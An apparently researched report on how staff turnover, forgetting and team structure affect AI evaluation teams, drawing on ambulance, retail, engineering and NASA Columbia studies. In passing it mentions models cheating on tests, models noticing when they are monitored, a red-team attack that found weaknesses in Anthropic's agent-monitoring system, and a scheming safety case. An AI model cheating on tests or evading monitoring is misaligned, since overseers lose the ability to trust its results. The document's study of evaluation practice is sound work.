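The team loses 229 units even if nobody resigns. Four ordinary departures remove another 161, or 16% of the original stock. This share is much smaller than the 40% of staff who leave, because part of their experience would have faded anyway and part of it stays with the team. With a retention rate of 0.5 for leavers, the upper end of the ambulance estimates, the team would keep about 663 units.

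The last row has the same turnover rate as the one above it, but the team loses far more. This case may be common in AI, because other companies will usually try hardest to recruit the best testers, and the most experienced people have the most to offer them.

In the ambulance study, a paramedic with 50% more experience delivered patients about 40 seconds sooner, a saving of roughly 2%. If the same relationship held for other teams, even a large fall in a team's stock of knowledge would make little difference to its results.

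Lost knowledge probably does more harm in AI testing, since a single gap in what a tester knows can spoil a whole result. The next section looks at how much staff departures damage performance across many kinds of work.

The formula is more encouraging for teams that hire replacements. At the stayers' rate of 0.77 per quarter, an evaluator's useful experience levels off at about 4.4 quarters' worth of work, however long they stay in the job. A newcomer who does the same amount of testing would reach 65% of that level in a year and 88% in two years.

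If λ were 0.95, a newcomer would reach only 19% of a veteran's eventual level by the end of the first year and 34% by the end of the second. Veterans are therefore harder to replace when experience lasts. Faster forgetting lets new staff catch up sooner, but it hurts a team that stands idle.

This calculation assumes that newcomers learn as much from each test as veterans do. David and Brachet couldn't rule that out for paramedics, but their estimate was very imprecise. The calculation also assumes that the team has enough tests for everyone. In a team that evaluates four major models a year, a newcomer will have seen only four by the end of the first year, and may have watched a colleague do the difficult parts.

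### Do professionals forget less?

*Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* (Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks, 2008) analysed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm, whose work is closer in some ways to AI evaluation. The firm improved with experience and showed "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". It also learned faster as it gained experience, whereas factories usually improve more slowly over time.

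Several things could explain why engineers seem to forget so much less than ambulance companies. Engineers probably keep more written records, since each project produces drawings and calculations that colleagues can look up later. An ambulance crew treating someone at the roadside has no time to look anything up. Methods for designing buildings also change fairly slowly. These explanations are speculative, and the engineering result comes from a single firm, which may have been unusually good at keeping its staff or its files.

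*Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* (Agrawal and Muthulingam, 2015) examined 2,732 attempts to improve quality at 295 parts suppliers of one car manufacturer. Each year, the suppliers lost more than 16% of the quality gains from ordinary experience and 13% of those from deliberate improvement projects. They kept more of what they had learned when they had built it into technology. Gains from improving production processes faded, but gains from quality assurance did not.

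| Work | Estimated share left after a year | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships | About 3% | Argote, Beckman and Epple |
| Liberty ships, with archive data | 35% to about 69%, possibly all | Thompson, partly from other writers' summaries |
| Pizza franchises | About 5% | Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), cited by David and Brachet |
| Ambulance companies | About 25% | David and Brachet |
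| Aircraft | About 60%, disputed | Benkard, cited by David and Brachet |
| Car-parts suppliers | Roughly 84% to 87% of quality gains | Agrawal and Muthulingam |
| Architectural engineering | Nearly all | Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured different things and controlled for different factors. High staff turnover is a more plausible explanation for the low figures than David and Brachet's suggestion that service businesses may be worse than manufacturers at preventing forgetting. The pizza franchises and ambulance companies fit that suggestion, but the engineering firm is also a service business and seems to have forgotten almost nothing. David and Brachet describe high turnover as a feature of ambulance work, and earlier researchers suspected it in the pizza franchises.

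AI evaluation resembles the engineering firm's work in some respects, because much of it ends up as code, logs and reports. The result for suppliers also suggests that turning lessons into software is worthwhile. If a tester notices that models are cheating in a particular way and writes a program to detect it, the program will still work after the tester has left. But it will stop being useful when models start cheating in a different way, a problem that engineers who design buildings don't have.

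### When the tests themselves go out of date

The retention rate falls when people forget how to do something, and also when what they know stops being useful. The second kind of loss is probably large in AI testing, given how quickly AISI's longest hacking tasks became easy.

David and Brachet point out that departures matter less when technology changes quickly. If old experience has lost most of its value, a company loses little when the person who has it leaves. In their model, the loss from a departure for each unit of past experience is the stayers' retention rate minus the leavers' rate, which is 0.77 − 0.37 = 0.40 for paramedics.

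Suppose a new type of AI model suddenly halves the value of all earlier testing experience. After a quarter, the team of ten would then have a stock of about 385 units if everyone stayed and 305 if four people left. The departures would reduce the stock by about 80 units instead of 161, so retaining those four people's past experience would be worth half as much as before.

Faster forgetting also makes recent work more important. At the stayers' rate of 0.77 and a steady pace of testing, about 23% of a team's useful experience comes from the latest quarter. If that rate fell by half, the share would be 61%. A government team in this position would suffer badly from losing access to new models, even if generous retention bonuses kept all its staff.

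But experienced evaluators are still not easy to replace, because some of their knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. The formula misses this by treating experience as a single quantity. Knowing the answers to last year's tasks may become worthless almost at once, but the habit of distrusting a surprisingly low score and the ability to tell a weak model from a broken test environment should remain useful for years.

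Experience may also help people learn the tests that replace the old ones. The engineering firm learned faster as it gained experience. If evaluators do too, a veteran will work out sooner than a newcomer how to test a kind of model that neither has seen before.

How fast a team loses what it has learned depends on its mix of skills. When tests change quickly, managers should worry more about which skills they lose than about how many people leave. They have most reason to keep the people who can design a new test or explain a strange result, even if others know the current tests better.

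A company or institute could measure some of this forgetting itself by keeping an older model whose abilities its best testers had already established, and asking its current staff to test it without seeing the earlier scores. If they got much lower scores from the model, the team would have lost some of its skill at elicitation. The exercise would need to use tasks that the current staff had not practised on. It would detect a loss of skill even if headcount had not changed, but it would not show whether the staff could test the newest models.

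## When do departures damage a team's work?

Departures caused more than half of the forgetting in the ambulance companies, but a team can lose experience without its work becoming noticeably worse. On average, organisations with high turnover perform only slightly worse than others. The damage tends to be greater when managers or well-connected people leave, and smaller when a team has clear roles and procedures. Much of the evidence comes from shops, restaurants and groups of students. It applies better to routine AI evaluation work, such as running existing tests, than to designing new ones.

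### How big is the average effect?

Researchers usually express the link between turnover and performance as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near 0 means high-turnover teams do about as well as low-turnover ones, and a negative correlation means high-turnover teams tend to do worse. A meta-analysis averages the correlations from many studies.

Three meta-analyses published in 2013 all found that higher turnover went with worse performance, but the size of the correlation varied. Park and Shaw found an average of −0.15, while *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) found only −0.03. One likely reason is that they used different studies. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) compared the three lists of studies and found that only 29 studies were on all of them, while more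 than 90 papers were on just one. It then merged the lists, added newer work and found an average correlation of −0.04 across 121 studies of performance.

These correlations are small, so turnover alone is a poor guide to which teams do good work. Suppose somebody divides 200 teams into a low-turnover half and a high-turnover half. If the correlation is −0.15, about 55 of the 100 low-turnover teams will also be in the better-performing half. If it is −0.04, about 51 will be, compared with 50 by chance. (The estimates of 55 and 51 assume that turnover and performance follow the usual bell-shaped distribution.)

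The link is stronger for some kinds of performance. The later synthesis by Hancock and colleagues gives these averages:

| Kind of performance | Correlation with turnover |
|---|---|
| Financial performance | −0.03 |
| Efficiency | −0.11 |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.15 |
| Quality of service | −0.22 |
| Innovation | −0.23 |

A company's profits depend on prices, competitors and much else that its staff can't control, so it makes sense that turnover has little to do with them. The quality of a service depends more directly on the people who provide it. An evaluation team has no profits, and its work is closer to the last two rows of the table, so the overall average of −0.04 probably understates the link between turnover and performance in AI testing. Even −0.23 is modest, and would put about 57 of the 100 low-turnover teams in the better half.

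### Do departures cause the poor performance?

A correlation between turnover and poor performance doesn't by itself show that departures damage a team's work. People may leave because their organisation is failing, or a bad manager may both drive staff away and make poor decisions. Park and Shaw found that the correlation between turnover and performance was −0.17 for layoffs and −0.01 for dismissals. Companies often lay people off because business is already bad, so some of the −0.17 may reflect the trouble that led to the layoffs. When a company dismisses somebody, it usually thinks that person's work is poor, and a better replacement may make up for the disruption.

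The timing of measurements gives mixed evidence on whether departures harm performance. In the synthesis by Hancock and colleagues, studies that measured turnover first and performance later found a correlation of −0.17, compared with −0.06 for studies that measured both at once, as we would expect if departures do harm after a delay. But studies that collected data over longer periods found no clear relationship, which suggests that some of the correlation comes from lasting differences between well-run and badly run organisations. Good past performance did not clearly predict lower turnover, which is weak evidence against the idea that people mostly leave because performance is poor.

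The correlation also varied with the source of the data. It was −0.06 in studies that relied on a manager or other informant and −0.03 in studies that used company records. Departures probably do some harm on average, but nobody knows precisely how much, and it is more useful to ask which departures do the most harm.

### When managers leave

Hancock and colleagues found that turnover was more strongly associated with poor performance among managers (a correlation of −0.14) than among staff with no supervisory duties (−0.05). *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) found that sales fell after managers left in both of the retail chains it studied. The cause is uncertain here too, because managers may quit or be dismissed when a shop is already heading for a bad year.

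The closest equivalent in AI testing is the person who runs a testing team day to day. The director of an institute is a worse match, since CAISI's testers kept working while its directors changed. A testing lead decides which strange results deserve another week's work and which colleague should look at them. If the lead leaves, the remaining team may be as skilled as before but spend its time on the wrong things.

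### When one departure leads to another

Turnover in an organisation had a correlation of 0.35 with other changes in its workforce, such as transfers and dismissals, far stronger than any of its correlations with performance. Hancock and colleagues interpret this as contagion. When people see a colleague find a good job elsewhere, they realise they could do the same, and those who remain have more work and fewer friends in the office.

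One departure may plausibly cause the next, but the 0.35 figure has more ordinary explanations too. If rival companies start offering higher salaries, several people may leave in the same month without influencing one another. Some of the studies also compared two measures of turnover in the same organisation, which tend to rise and fall together anyway. The figure is good evidence that departures cluster, but weaker evidence that each one causes the next.

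For planning, whether departures cluster matters more than why they do. In 2024, for example, people left OpenAI in groups. A team that could easily replace one person a year for four years may not cope if all four leave in the same spring, because nobody will be left to train their replacements.

When popular colleagues leave, others may be especially likely to follow. *The right friends in the right places* (2016) found that people with ties to highly sought-after colleagues were less likely to resign, in both organisations it covered. People who connected separate groups also left less often, but only if they were fairly senior. According to Georgetown University's summary of the research, when such well-connected people do leave, others often follow. The most damaging resignation may therefore be one of the rarest, so a manager who looks only at past turnover could easily fail to prepare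 for it.

### Losing the people who connect a team

A departure can damage a team's work when colleagues relied on that person to reach one another. *Turnover social capital losses and performance* examined 38 restaurants in one chain and found that losing such people hurt performance. The decline was clearer in restaurants with low overall turnover, but the overall turnover rate did not consistently predict performance.

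Johnson, one of the researchers, said in the University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs* that much of the damage comes from the first few highly central people who leave. He also pointed out that restaurants can lose up to 90% of their staff in a year, which makes them a weak test of the idea, because staff who expect their colleagues to leave soon have little reason to build a network around them. Johnson thinks the effect could be stronger in more stable workplaces.

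If he is right, a first departure would do more damage to an evaluation team that has kept the same members for several years than to a team used to people leaving. The most damaging loss might be the tester who knows both the engineers who built the model and the people who write the public report.

### Can some turnover be good for a team?

One argument for moderate turnover is that the people who leave are often the ones who suited the job least. In Zubanov and Shakina's simple model of this, workers are either good or bad matches for the job, bad matches are more likely to leave, and each replacement is drawn at random from a similar mix of people.

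In a hypothetical team of ten, five members suit the job and produce 12 units of work a month each, while the other five produce 8, so the average is 10. Those who don't suit the job are twice as likely to leave. The first person to go therefore has a two-thirds chance of being one of them, and an expected output of about 9.3 units. An average replacement produces 10, so the team gains about 0.7 units a month. The gain from each departure shrinks as more people leave, because fewer of the remaining original members are bad matches. If all ten leave, the new team is no better than the old one, and the organisation has had to cope with ten disruptions.

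A one-month vacancy can easily cancel even the first gain, because the team loses 9.3 units and needs 14 months of the replacement's better work to make them up. If rival employers mainly recruit the best people, as they often do in AI, even the first departure lowers the team's average in the model.

Zubanov and Shakina found different effects of sales staff turnover in two retail chains. In one, a little turnover seemed to help, and the overall cost was about zero. In the other, more turnover always meant lower sales, and the cost was about 1% of sales. This second chain relied more on its workers' knowledge, paid better and hired more carefully, so it had fewer poorly suited workers to lose. AI evaluation teams are more like the second chain, since they hire specialists through several rounds of interviews.

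The general evidence for an ideal amount of turnover is thin. Hancock and colleagues used data from 35 studies to test whether performance rises and then falls as turnover increases. Their estimate for the curve was tiny, at 0.004. They read it as a sign that moderate turnover is best, but in the standard equation that Zubanov and Shakina describe, a positive number implies that performance is lowest at moderate turnover.

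New ideas are a better reason to want some turnover. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* extends James March's well-known computer simulation, in which members adopt their organisation's beliefs so thoroughly that it has nothing left to learn from them. Low levels of turnover reduced this problem. A similar problem could arise in a testing team whose members all learned to evaluate chatbots and now have to evaluate agents that work unsupervised for days. The benefit found in the simulation is hard to reconcile with the −0.23 for innovation, unless most of the organisations in those studies had more turnover than was good for them or took little notice of newcomers' suggestions.

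### What happens when researchers decide who leaves

Experiments avoid most doubts about whether departures cause the damage. Rao and Argote (2006) put 240 people into three-person groups, some with a clear division of roles and some without, and replaced members in some groups of each kind. Turnover did less harm to the groups with defined roles. A newcomer to such a group can see which job is vacant, without first having to work out what the last person did.

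*The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) reports an experiment that varied who could talk to whom in 109 groups of four, drawn from a university's pool of volunteers. Each group had to build a small program that sorted news articles, removed duplicates and let a user search them. The researchers taught each member about a different component but didn't tell them that the others had learned something else. The members worked on separate computers and could only exchange text messages. In "all-to-all" groups, anyone could write to anyone, while in "hub" groups, three members could write only to the fourth.

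After half an hour of practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups. The newcomer had received the same training but had never used the software. The groups then had 30 minutes to build the program and, in most cases, five more to suggest new features for it. Their statistical model implies these averages:

| Type of group | Errors in the program | New features, compared with the first row |
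|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, same members | 2.2 | – |
| All-to-all, one member replaced | 2.9 | 1.3 fewer |
| Hub, same members | 2.8 | 1.8 fewer |
| Hub, one member replaced | 1.2 | 0.4 fewer |

Replacing a member seems to have hurt the all-to-all groups and helped the hub groups. The all-to-all groups' rise from 2.2 to 2.9 errors is too uncertain to mean much alone, but there is better evidence that the two kinds of group responded differently.

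This may be because members of hub groups sent a much larger share of their messages to the newcomer, whereas all-to-all groups tended to ignore the new person. In one all-to-all group, a member told another that the newcomer was just doing random things. The all-to-all groups that stayed together had the strongest transactive memory, or shared knowledge of who knows what. This knowledge helped all-to-all groups until somebody left, when part of it became wrong.

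Argote and colleagues also cite a 2007 experiment by Lewis and others, in which groups that replaced one member did worse than both groups that kept all their members and groups that replaced everyone. The remaining members expected the newcomer to fill the departed member's role, whether or not it suited the newcomer's skills.

These results help explain the conflicting evidence on innovation. Wells and Pelz (1966), which Argote and colleagues mention, found that turnover improved the performance of groups of scientists. New members can bring new ideas, but the ideas are useful only if somebody asks for them.

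Losing the central member of a hub group did no more damage than losing one of the others. The groups made 1.22 errors in one case and 1.23 in the other. However, the researchers picked the central member at random and immediately gave the replacement the same training and position. At work, people usually become central because they are experienced or trusted, and a successor doesn't inherit that trust. Despite their apparent conflict, this study and the restaurant study are compatible if a central person's experience and relationships matter more than the position itself.

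The experiment also leaves out most of what makes a departure damaging. The members had known each other for half an hour, the replacement arrived at once, and no departing member took years of experience away. It is good evidence about how groups treat newcomers, but not about what a testing team loses when its best specialist resigns.

### Can procedures take the place of experience?

*Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (Ton and Huckman, 2008) analysed 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with more turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. Turnover did a lot of harm in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from the company's standard procedures, but no measurable harm where managers insisted that staff follow the procedures.

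This is encouraging because the stores all belonged to the same chain and presumably had much the same rules, but differed in whether managers enforced them. A testing institute that has published an excellent handbook may get little protection from it if its staff habitually improvise. However, managers who enforce procedures may be better managers in other ways, which could also help their stores cope with departures. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks.

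Procedures may protect an organisation against moderate turnover but not against high turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2019) followed 30 divisions of one public agency. On tasks with many prescribed rules, the divisions performed best when turnover was moderate. One explanation is that after enough departures, nobody is left who can teach the rules or handle cases they don't cover. As part of a government, the agency is more like AISI or CAISI than a shop is, but its rule-bound tasks may have little in common with testing AI.

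When people can't reduce their work to rules, a chain of command may protect it against departures instead. Carley's 1992 simulation, *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, compared hierarchies with teams. Both faced a long series of similar but never identical problems, each too complex for any one person to understand fully, and members made decisions from experience. Teams learned faster and reached a higher level of performance, but hierarchies suffered less from high turnover, especially when the task couldn't be split into separate parts.

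In both the simulation and the hub experiment, informal groups do well while their members stay, but more centralised groups cope better when members change, though a hub is not quite the same as a hierarchy. Carley's simulated problems are also more like AI testing than the work in most of the other studies is, because each new AI model is similar but not identical to the last. But simulated people do only what the programmer assumed, so the match with an experiment on real people is stronger evidence than the simulation alone.

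### Running old tests and inventing new ones

Running an existing set of tests is partly routine, so Ton and Huckman's result applies fairly well to it, as does Rao and Argote's. A team with exact procedures and clear roles could probably replace several of the people who run the tests without getting worse results, provided the next model behaves like the last one.

Procedures written for earlier models may not work for the next one. In the hypothetical company at the start, the new staff followed procedure perfectly, but they got a misleadingly low score by running old tasks with old instructions. Bad service eventually reduces a shop's sales, but a testing team that underestimates a model may get no such warning, because nobody knows what the right score would have been. Procedures for AI testing therefore need to say when to stop relying on them. For instance, a team could require an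 experienced tester to try other methods whenever a new model scores lower than its predecessor.

Designing a new test is a different kind of work, so the −0.23 for innovation is more relevant here than the findings about shops, although inventing a product and inventing a test may not depend equally on experience. In the experiment by Argote and colleagues, groups had the most ideas for new features when everyone could talk to everyone and nobody had left. Hub groups with a newcomer had almost as many. This suggests that test designers should be free to talk to one another, and that somebody should be responsible for asking new members what they think.

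Carley's finding about tasks that can't be split applies to designing tests and interpreting strange results. Ten testers can divide a set of 50 hacking tasks, and if one leaves, the others can take over that person's five or six tasks. Explaining a surprising score is harder to divide, because several causes may have interacted to produce it. A senior person with the authority to pull the evidence together would help most with this work and be one of the hardest to replace.

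In small teams, the same people often do both kinds of work. These teams could use fixed roles and a single coordinator in the hurried weeks before a release, then work more informally between releases, when they design the next tests. No study has tested this with evaluators. The right amount of structure also depends on how long people are likely to stay. A team that expects to keep its members for five years can rely on how well they know one another, but that probably won't work for a team that replaces a third of its members every year. AISI may be closer to the second kind, since some of its staff describe the job as a "tour of duty".

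## Should evaluators work apart from the teams that build the models?

Evaluators can form a separate team with its own reporting line or be embedded in the core teams that build the models. Separate teams find it easier to report bad news, while embedded evaluators hear about a new model sooner and have more say in its design. The best arrangement is probably a mixture, with evaluators spending much of their time with a core team but answering to a manager outside it. Nobody seems to have compared these arrangements directly in AI companies, so the case for a mixture rests on interviews, arguments and the experience of other industries.

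### What people in similar jobs describe

The closest evidence comes from staff who do "responsible AI" work, which mostly means checking products for problems such as bias, invasions of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 of these staff at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people, some of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with red teams. More than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience.

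Many of these people were isolated. Of the 26 people in the study by Rakova and colleagues, 14 worked alone and 11 did the work on top of their official jobs. One red team that Ren and colleagues heard about was made up of four part-time interns. On another project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system.

They also tended to arrive late. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red-teaming started after developers had built the software, and four described cases where it started just before release. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them when a model was already trained, which led to a scramble before the launch.

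Without formal authority, staff relied on personal relationships. One ethics worker in the study by Ali and colleagues would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Reorganisations could suddenly end these relationships. An intern who had three managers in three months could not find out which projects his colleagues had already tried. Rakova and colleagues also found that whether anyone listened to a concern could depend on the seniority of the person who raised it.

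Ren and colleagues conclude that companies should embed red-teaming throughout development. Their interviews are good evidence against bringing testers in late, but weaker evidence against separate teams, because a company could involve a separate team from the start. The 14 people who worked alone had the opposite problem, because they had no team of their own to go back to.

The position of such staff has improved since these interviews began. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, responsible AI work usually depended on a few enthusiasts. Since 2023, more companies have created specialist jobs and regular procedures. Yet more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. Teams are often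 badly understaffed, and the jobs can be insecure.

That figure counts papers, many of which describe similar large companies. Most of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review can show that complaints are common but not which structure would reduce them. The review also includes the study by Rakova and colleagues, so the two are not independent evidence.

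These findings probably carry over to AI evaluation better than those from shops and ambulances, since ethics staff and evaluators work in the same industry and sometimes the same companies. Evaluators have an advantage over ethics staff, who struggled because nobody could say what score made a product fair enough. Several AI companies have published thresholds for dangerous abilities and promised to test for them, so an evaluator with a bad result can point to the company's own promise.

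### Why keep evaluators separate?

People report bad news more easily when the manager it embarrasses does not set their pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how companies may press internal safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model early because a launch date is near. Testers who work inside the development team are more exposed to this pressure, because the manager who wants the launch may also write their annual reviews.

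Separating evaluators from the builders is not enough, though. Ren and colleagues interviewed a man who worked for a firm that organisations hire to attack their AI systems. His team got into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Another outside tester said that his boss had hinted at the same thing on the fifth day of an exercise. Both men worked outside the teams that had built the systems, but they still depended on people who wanted the systems to pass. A separate reporting line therefore protects evaluators only if it ends with somebody who has no stake in the launch date.

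A central team can also notice risks that scattered specialists would miss. TNW made this point about OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its Preparedness work, writing that no single team had the whole picture afterwards. Suppose a model is fairly good at hacking and at noticing when people are monitoring it, but neither score crosses a threshold. A hacking expert in one product team and a monitoring expert in another might both approve the model, although the combination is more worrying than either ability alone. A regular meeting of embedded specialists could catch some of these cases, but somebody would need time to read all the results beforehand, and that person would be doing part of a central team's job.

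But central teams can file warnings without anyone acting on them, as TNW also mentions. One director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing whole products. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms, but the fairness team evidently had no right to insist on a review.

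It helps if a named person has to approve or reject each model, because colleagues and regulators can later ask that person for reasons. Few companies have written down such an arrangement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' safety frameworks, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI safety. The scores cover only what is in the documents, so a company with good informal arrangements could still score badly.

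Naming an owner can make the builders feel less responsible. Ali and colleagues report that some product staff treated ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to hand over all the work, even when only they understood the model. A company can reduce this problem by making the builders responsible for finding and fixing faults first, and the owner responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

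Specialists also need a way to get promoted. One person told Rakova and colleagues that many of the volunteers helping their team struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews. In product teams, careers usually depend on launches and business targets. A separate team can promote someone for designing a test that delayed a launch, and can decide who is competent to run such tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that safety-critical industries require proof of competence for safety jobs, while AI evaluation has no comparable system.

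A small separate team has few senior posts, and executives can close it quickly, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Embedded evaluators might be more likely to keep their jobs after such a decision, but their new duties might not include evaluation.

### Why embed them?

Some safety decisions are possible only before or during training. For example, if developers want a model to know little about making dangerous viruses, they can leave the relevant papers out of its training data. An evaluator who first sees the finished model can recommend safeguards, but retraining it would be extremely expensive. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff had better experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage.

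Giving a separate team the right to see plans early would help, but engineers also change plans in unscheduled conversations. An evaluator who works beside them is more likely to hear about such a change in time to object.

The drawback of working closely with the builders is that evaluators may start to think like them. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red-teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and become less creative. This is one person's view, but it fits psychological research on close-knit groups, whose members often keep their doubts to themselves. Separate teams can have this problem too, especially when they recruit from the same few companies.

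Access to current models and tools is a better argument for embedding evaluators. Most outside evaluators test a model by sending it requests over a connection the company provides. They cannot see how the company monitors its own AI agents or what permissions those agents have, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its system for monitoring agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

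The METR employee had much of an insider's access without joining Anthropic's staff. Evaluators can therefore work closely with a developer while keeping a separate employer or manager, which makes independence and access less of a trade-off. But the host can still withhold some access. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, they could not query the model involved. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies control the terms of such visits whether they invite the evaluators or pay them.

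Embedding evaluators should also make it more likely that somebody acts on their findings. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had, at least once, made recommendations that nobody implemented. Ethics staff who worked closely with product teams got around this problem by avoiding words like "ethics" and offering to help make a better product.

This tactic suits faults that a company would want to fix anyway, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. It is much less useful when the evaluator finds that the company shouldn't release the product. An evaluator who has spent a year building goodwill by being helpful may also find it harder to deliver that news than a stranger would.

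### Lending evaluators from a central team

A company can get many of the benefits of both arrangements by keeping a central team and lending its members to core teams. Rakova and colleagues found early versions of this, in which some responsible AI staff worked across product groups or sat inside them. For evaluators, it could work like this:

1. The central team hires and trains evaluators, looks after the shared tools, and decides on pay and promotion.
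2. When a core team starts planning a model, the central team lends it two evaluators. They attend its meetings and run early tests.
3. The two evaluators send their results to both teams at once, so that neither team can quietly drop a bad one.
4. Before release, evaluators who have not worked on the model repeat the most important tests.
5. If the teams disagree about a result, an executive who runs neither of them decides and records the reasons.
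6. After the release, the two evaluators return to the central team, and different people join the next project.

The fourth step addresses the worry that embedded evaluators will come to share the builders' assumptions. It is also the easiest to skip when a launch is close, so the company would have to make it a condition of release. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted to go further and let people at many levels veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. That would protect evaluators well, but a company that gave dozens of people an absolute veto might never release anything. A right to delay a release until the executive has replied in writing seems more realistic.

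Lending evaluators to core teams in rotation has drawbacks. A core team in a hurry may treat a borrowed evaluator as a spare engineer. Frequent rotation keeps evaluators independent but moves them on just as they start to understand how the core team works. A company with ten evaluators could lend pairs to three projects and keep four people for repeat tests and research, but a company with three would have only one person left after lending a pair.

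### Layers of checking

Banks and many other companies use a more formal arrangement known as the three lines of defence, which Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapts to AI companies. Each line is a group of people with a different job:

- **The builders** manage the risks of their own products. In an AI company, they would run the first tests and report the results.
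- **A risk team** gives the builders expert help, but also monitors and challenges what they do. It might notice that a low hacking score came from poor instructions and ask for a new test.
- **Internal audit** checks whether the builders and the risk team are both doing their jobs. It reports to the board of directors, so senior managers cannot keep its findings from the board.

The board needs internal audit because most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Suppose the builders test a model, the risk team approves the result, and the chief executive tells the board that all is well. An internal auditor could pick five recent tests, ask for the logs, and discover that the risk team had approved three of the tests without reading their logs. A team that only evaluates models would be unlikely to discover this.

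Evaluators could belong to any of these groups. Schuett advises against simply making an existing technical safety team the risk team, because its members rarely see risk management as their job. One sensible division would have the builders run routine tests, the risk team employ the specialists who design new tests and investigate strange results, and internal audit borrow a specialist when it needs one.

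Critics have found several weaknesses in how other industries use this system. Builders have an incentive to put profit first, and the risk team may be too close to them or know too little to challenge them. The risk team may also see only what the builders choose to show it. Having several layers can also create a false sense of security, since each group may relax if it expects another to catch mistakes.

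In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors, 75% said that their organisation used the system, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, chief auditors reported that managers of audited business units saw a bigger fall in risk than other managers did. This evidence is weak because it consists of opinions about risk and comes from the people who run the audits.

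*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) warns that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. An auditor trained in banking could check whether a committee met, but might not realise that the hacking test it discussed was badly designed.

A company could employ a permanent head of audit and bring in outside specialists for particular reviews. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, think this mix offers more flexibility over who sees sensitive information while keeping the audit independent. The EU's code of practice already requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board. But it lets them choose who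 does the checking, so a company could meet the requirement with auditors who know little about AI.

### NASA before and after the Columbia accident

NASA had a safety organisation throughout the space shuttle programme, but it did not prevent two disasters. In the second, the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 with seven astronauts on board, after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) looked for causes in NASA's organisation as well as in the foam.

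NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board in its first briefings that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this was not true in practice. Safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. The board described a "silent safety" system that lacked resources, staff, independence and authority because of budget cuts. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

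Independence and expertise were therefore both missing, and each shortage made the other worse. Safety engineers who have done no analysis of their own have little evidence with which to challenge a confident manager. If they also depend on that manager's programme for money and staff, they may never be able to do that analysis.

The board wanted NASA to take technical decisions away from the people responsible for the schedule. According to the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, it recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme, with complete control over technical requirements and any waivers of them. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over safety work at every level. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The equivalent in an AI company would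 be to stop the person in charge of a launch from deciding which tests the model can skip.

NASA set up independent engineering capacity and resumed flights in July 2005, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. The first new flight then lost another large piece of foam, from a different part of the tank. Independent engineers evidently had not removed the uncertainty about foam, but NASA did treat this warning as a reason to stop flights again for a redesign.

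The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weaker evidence of success than it sounds. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed the same, there would have been about a two-in-three chance of 22 safe flights.

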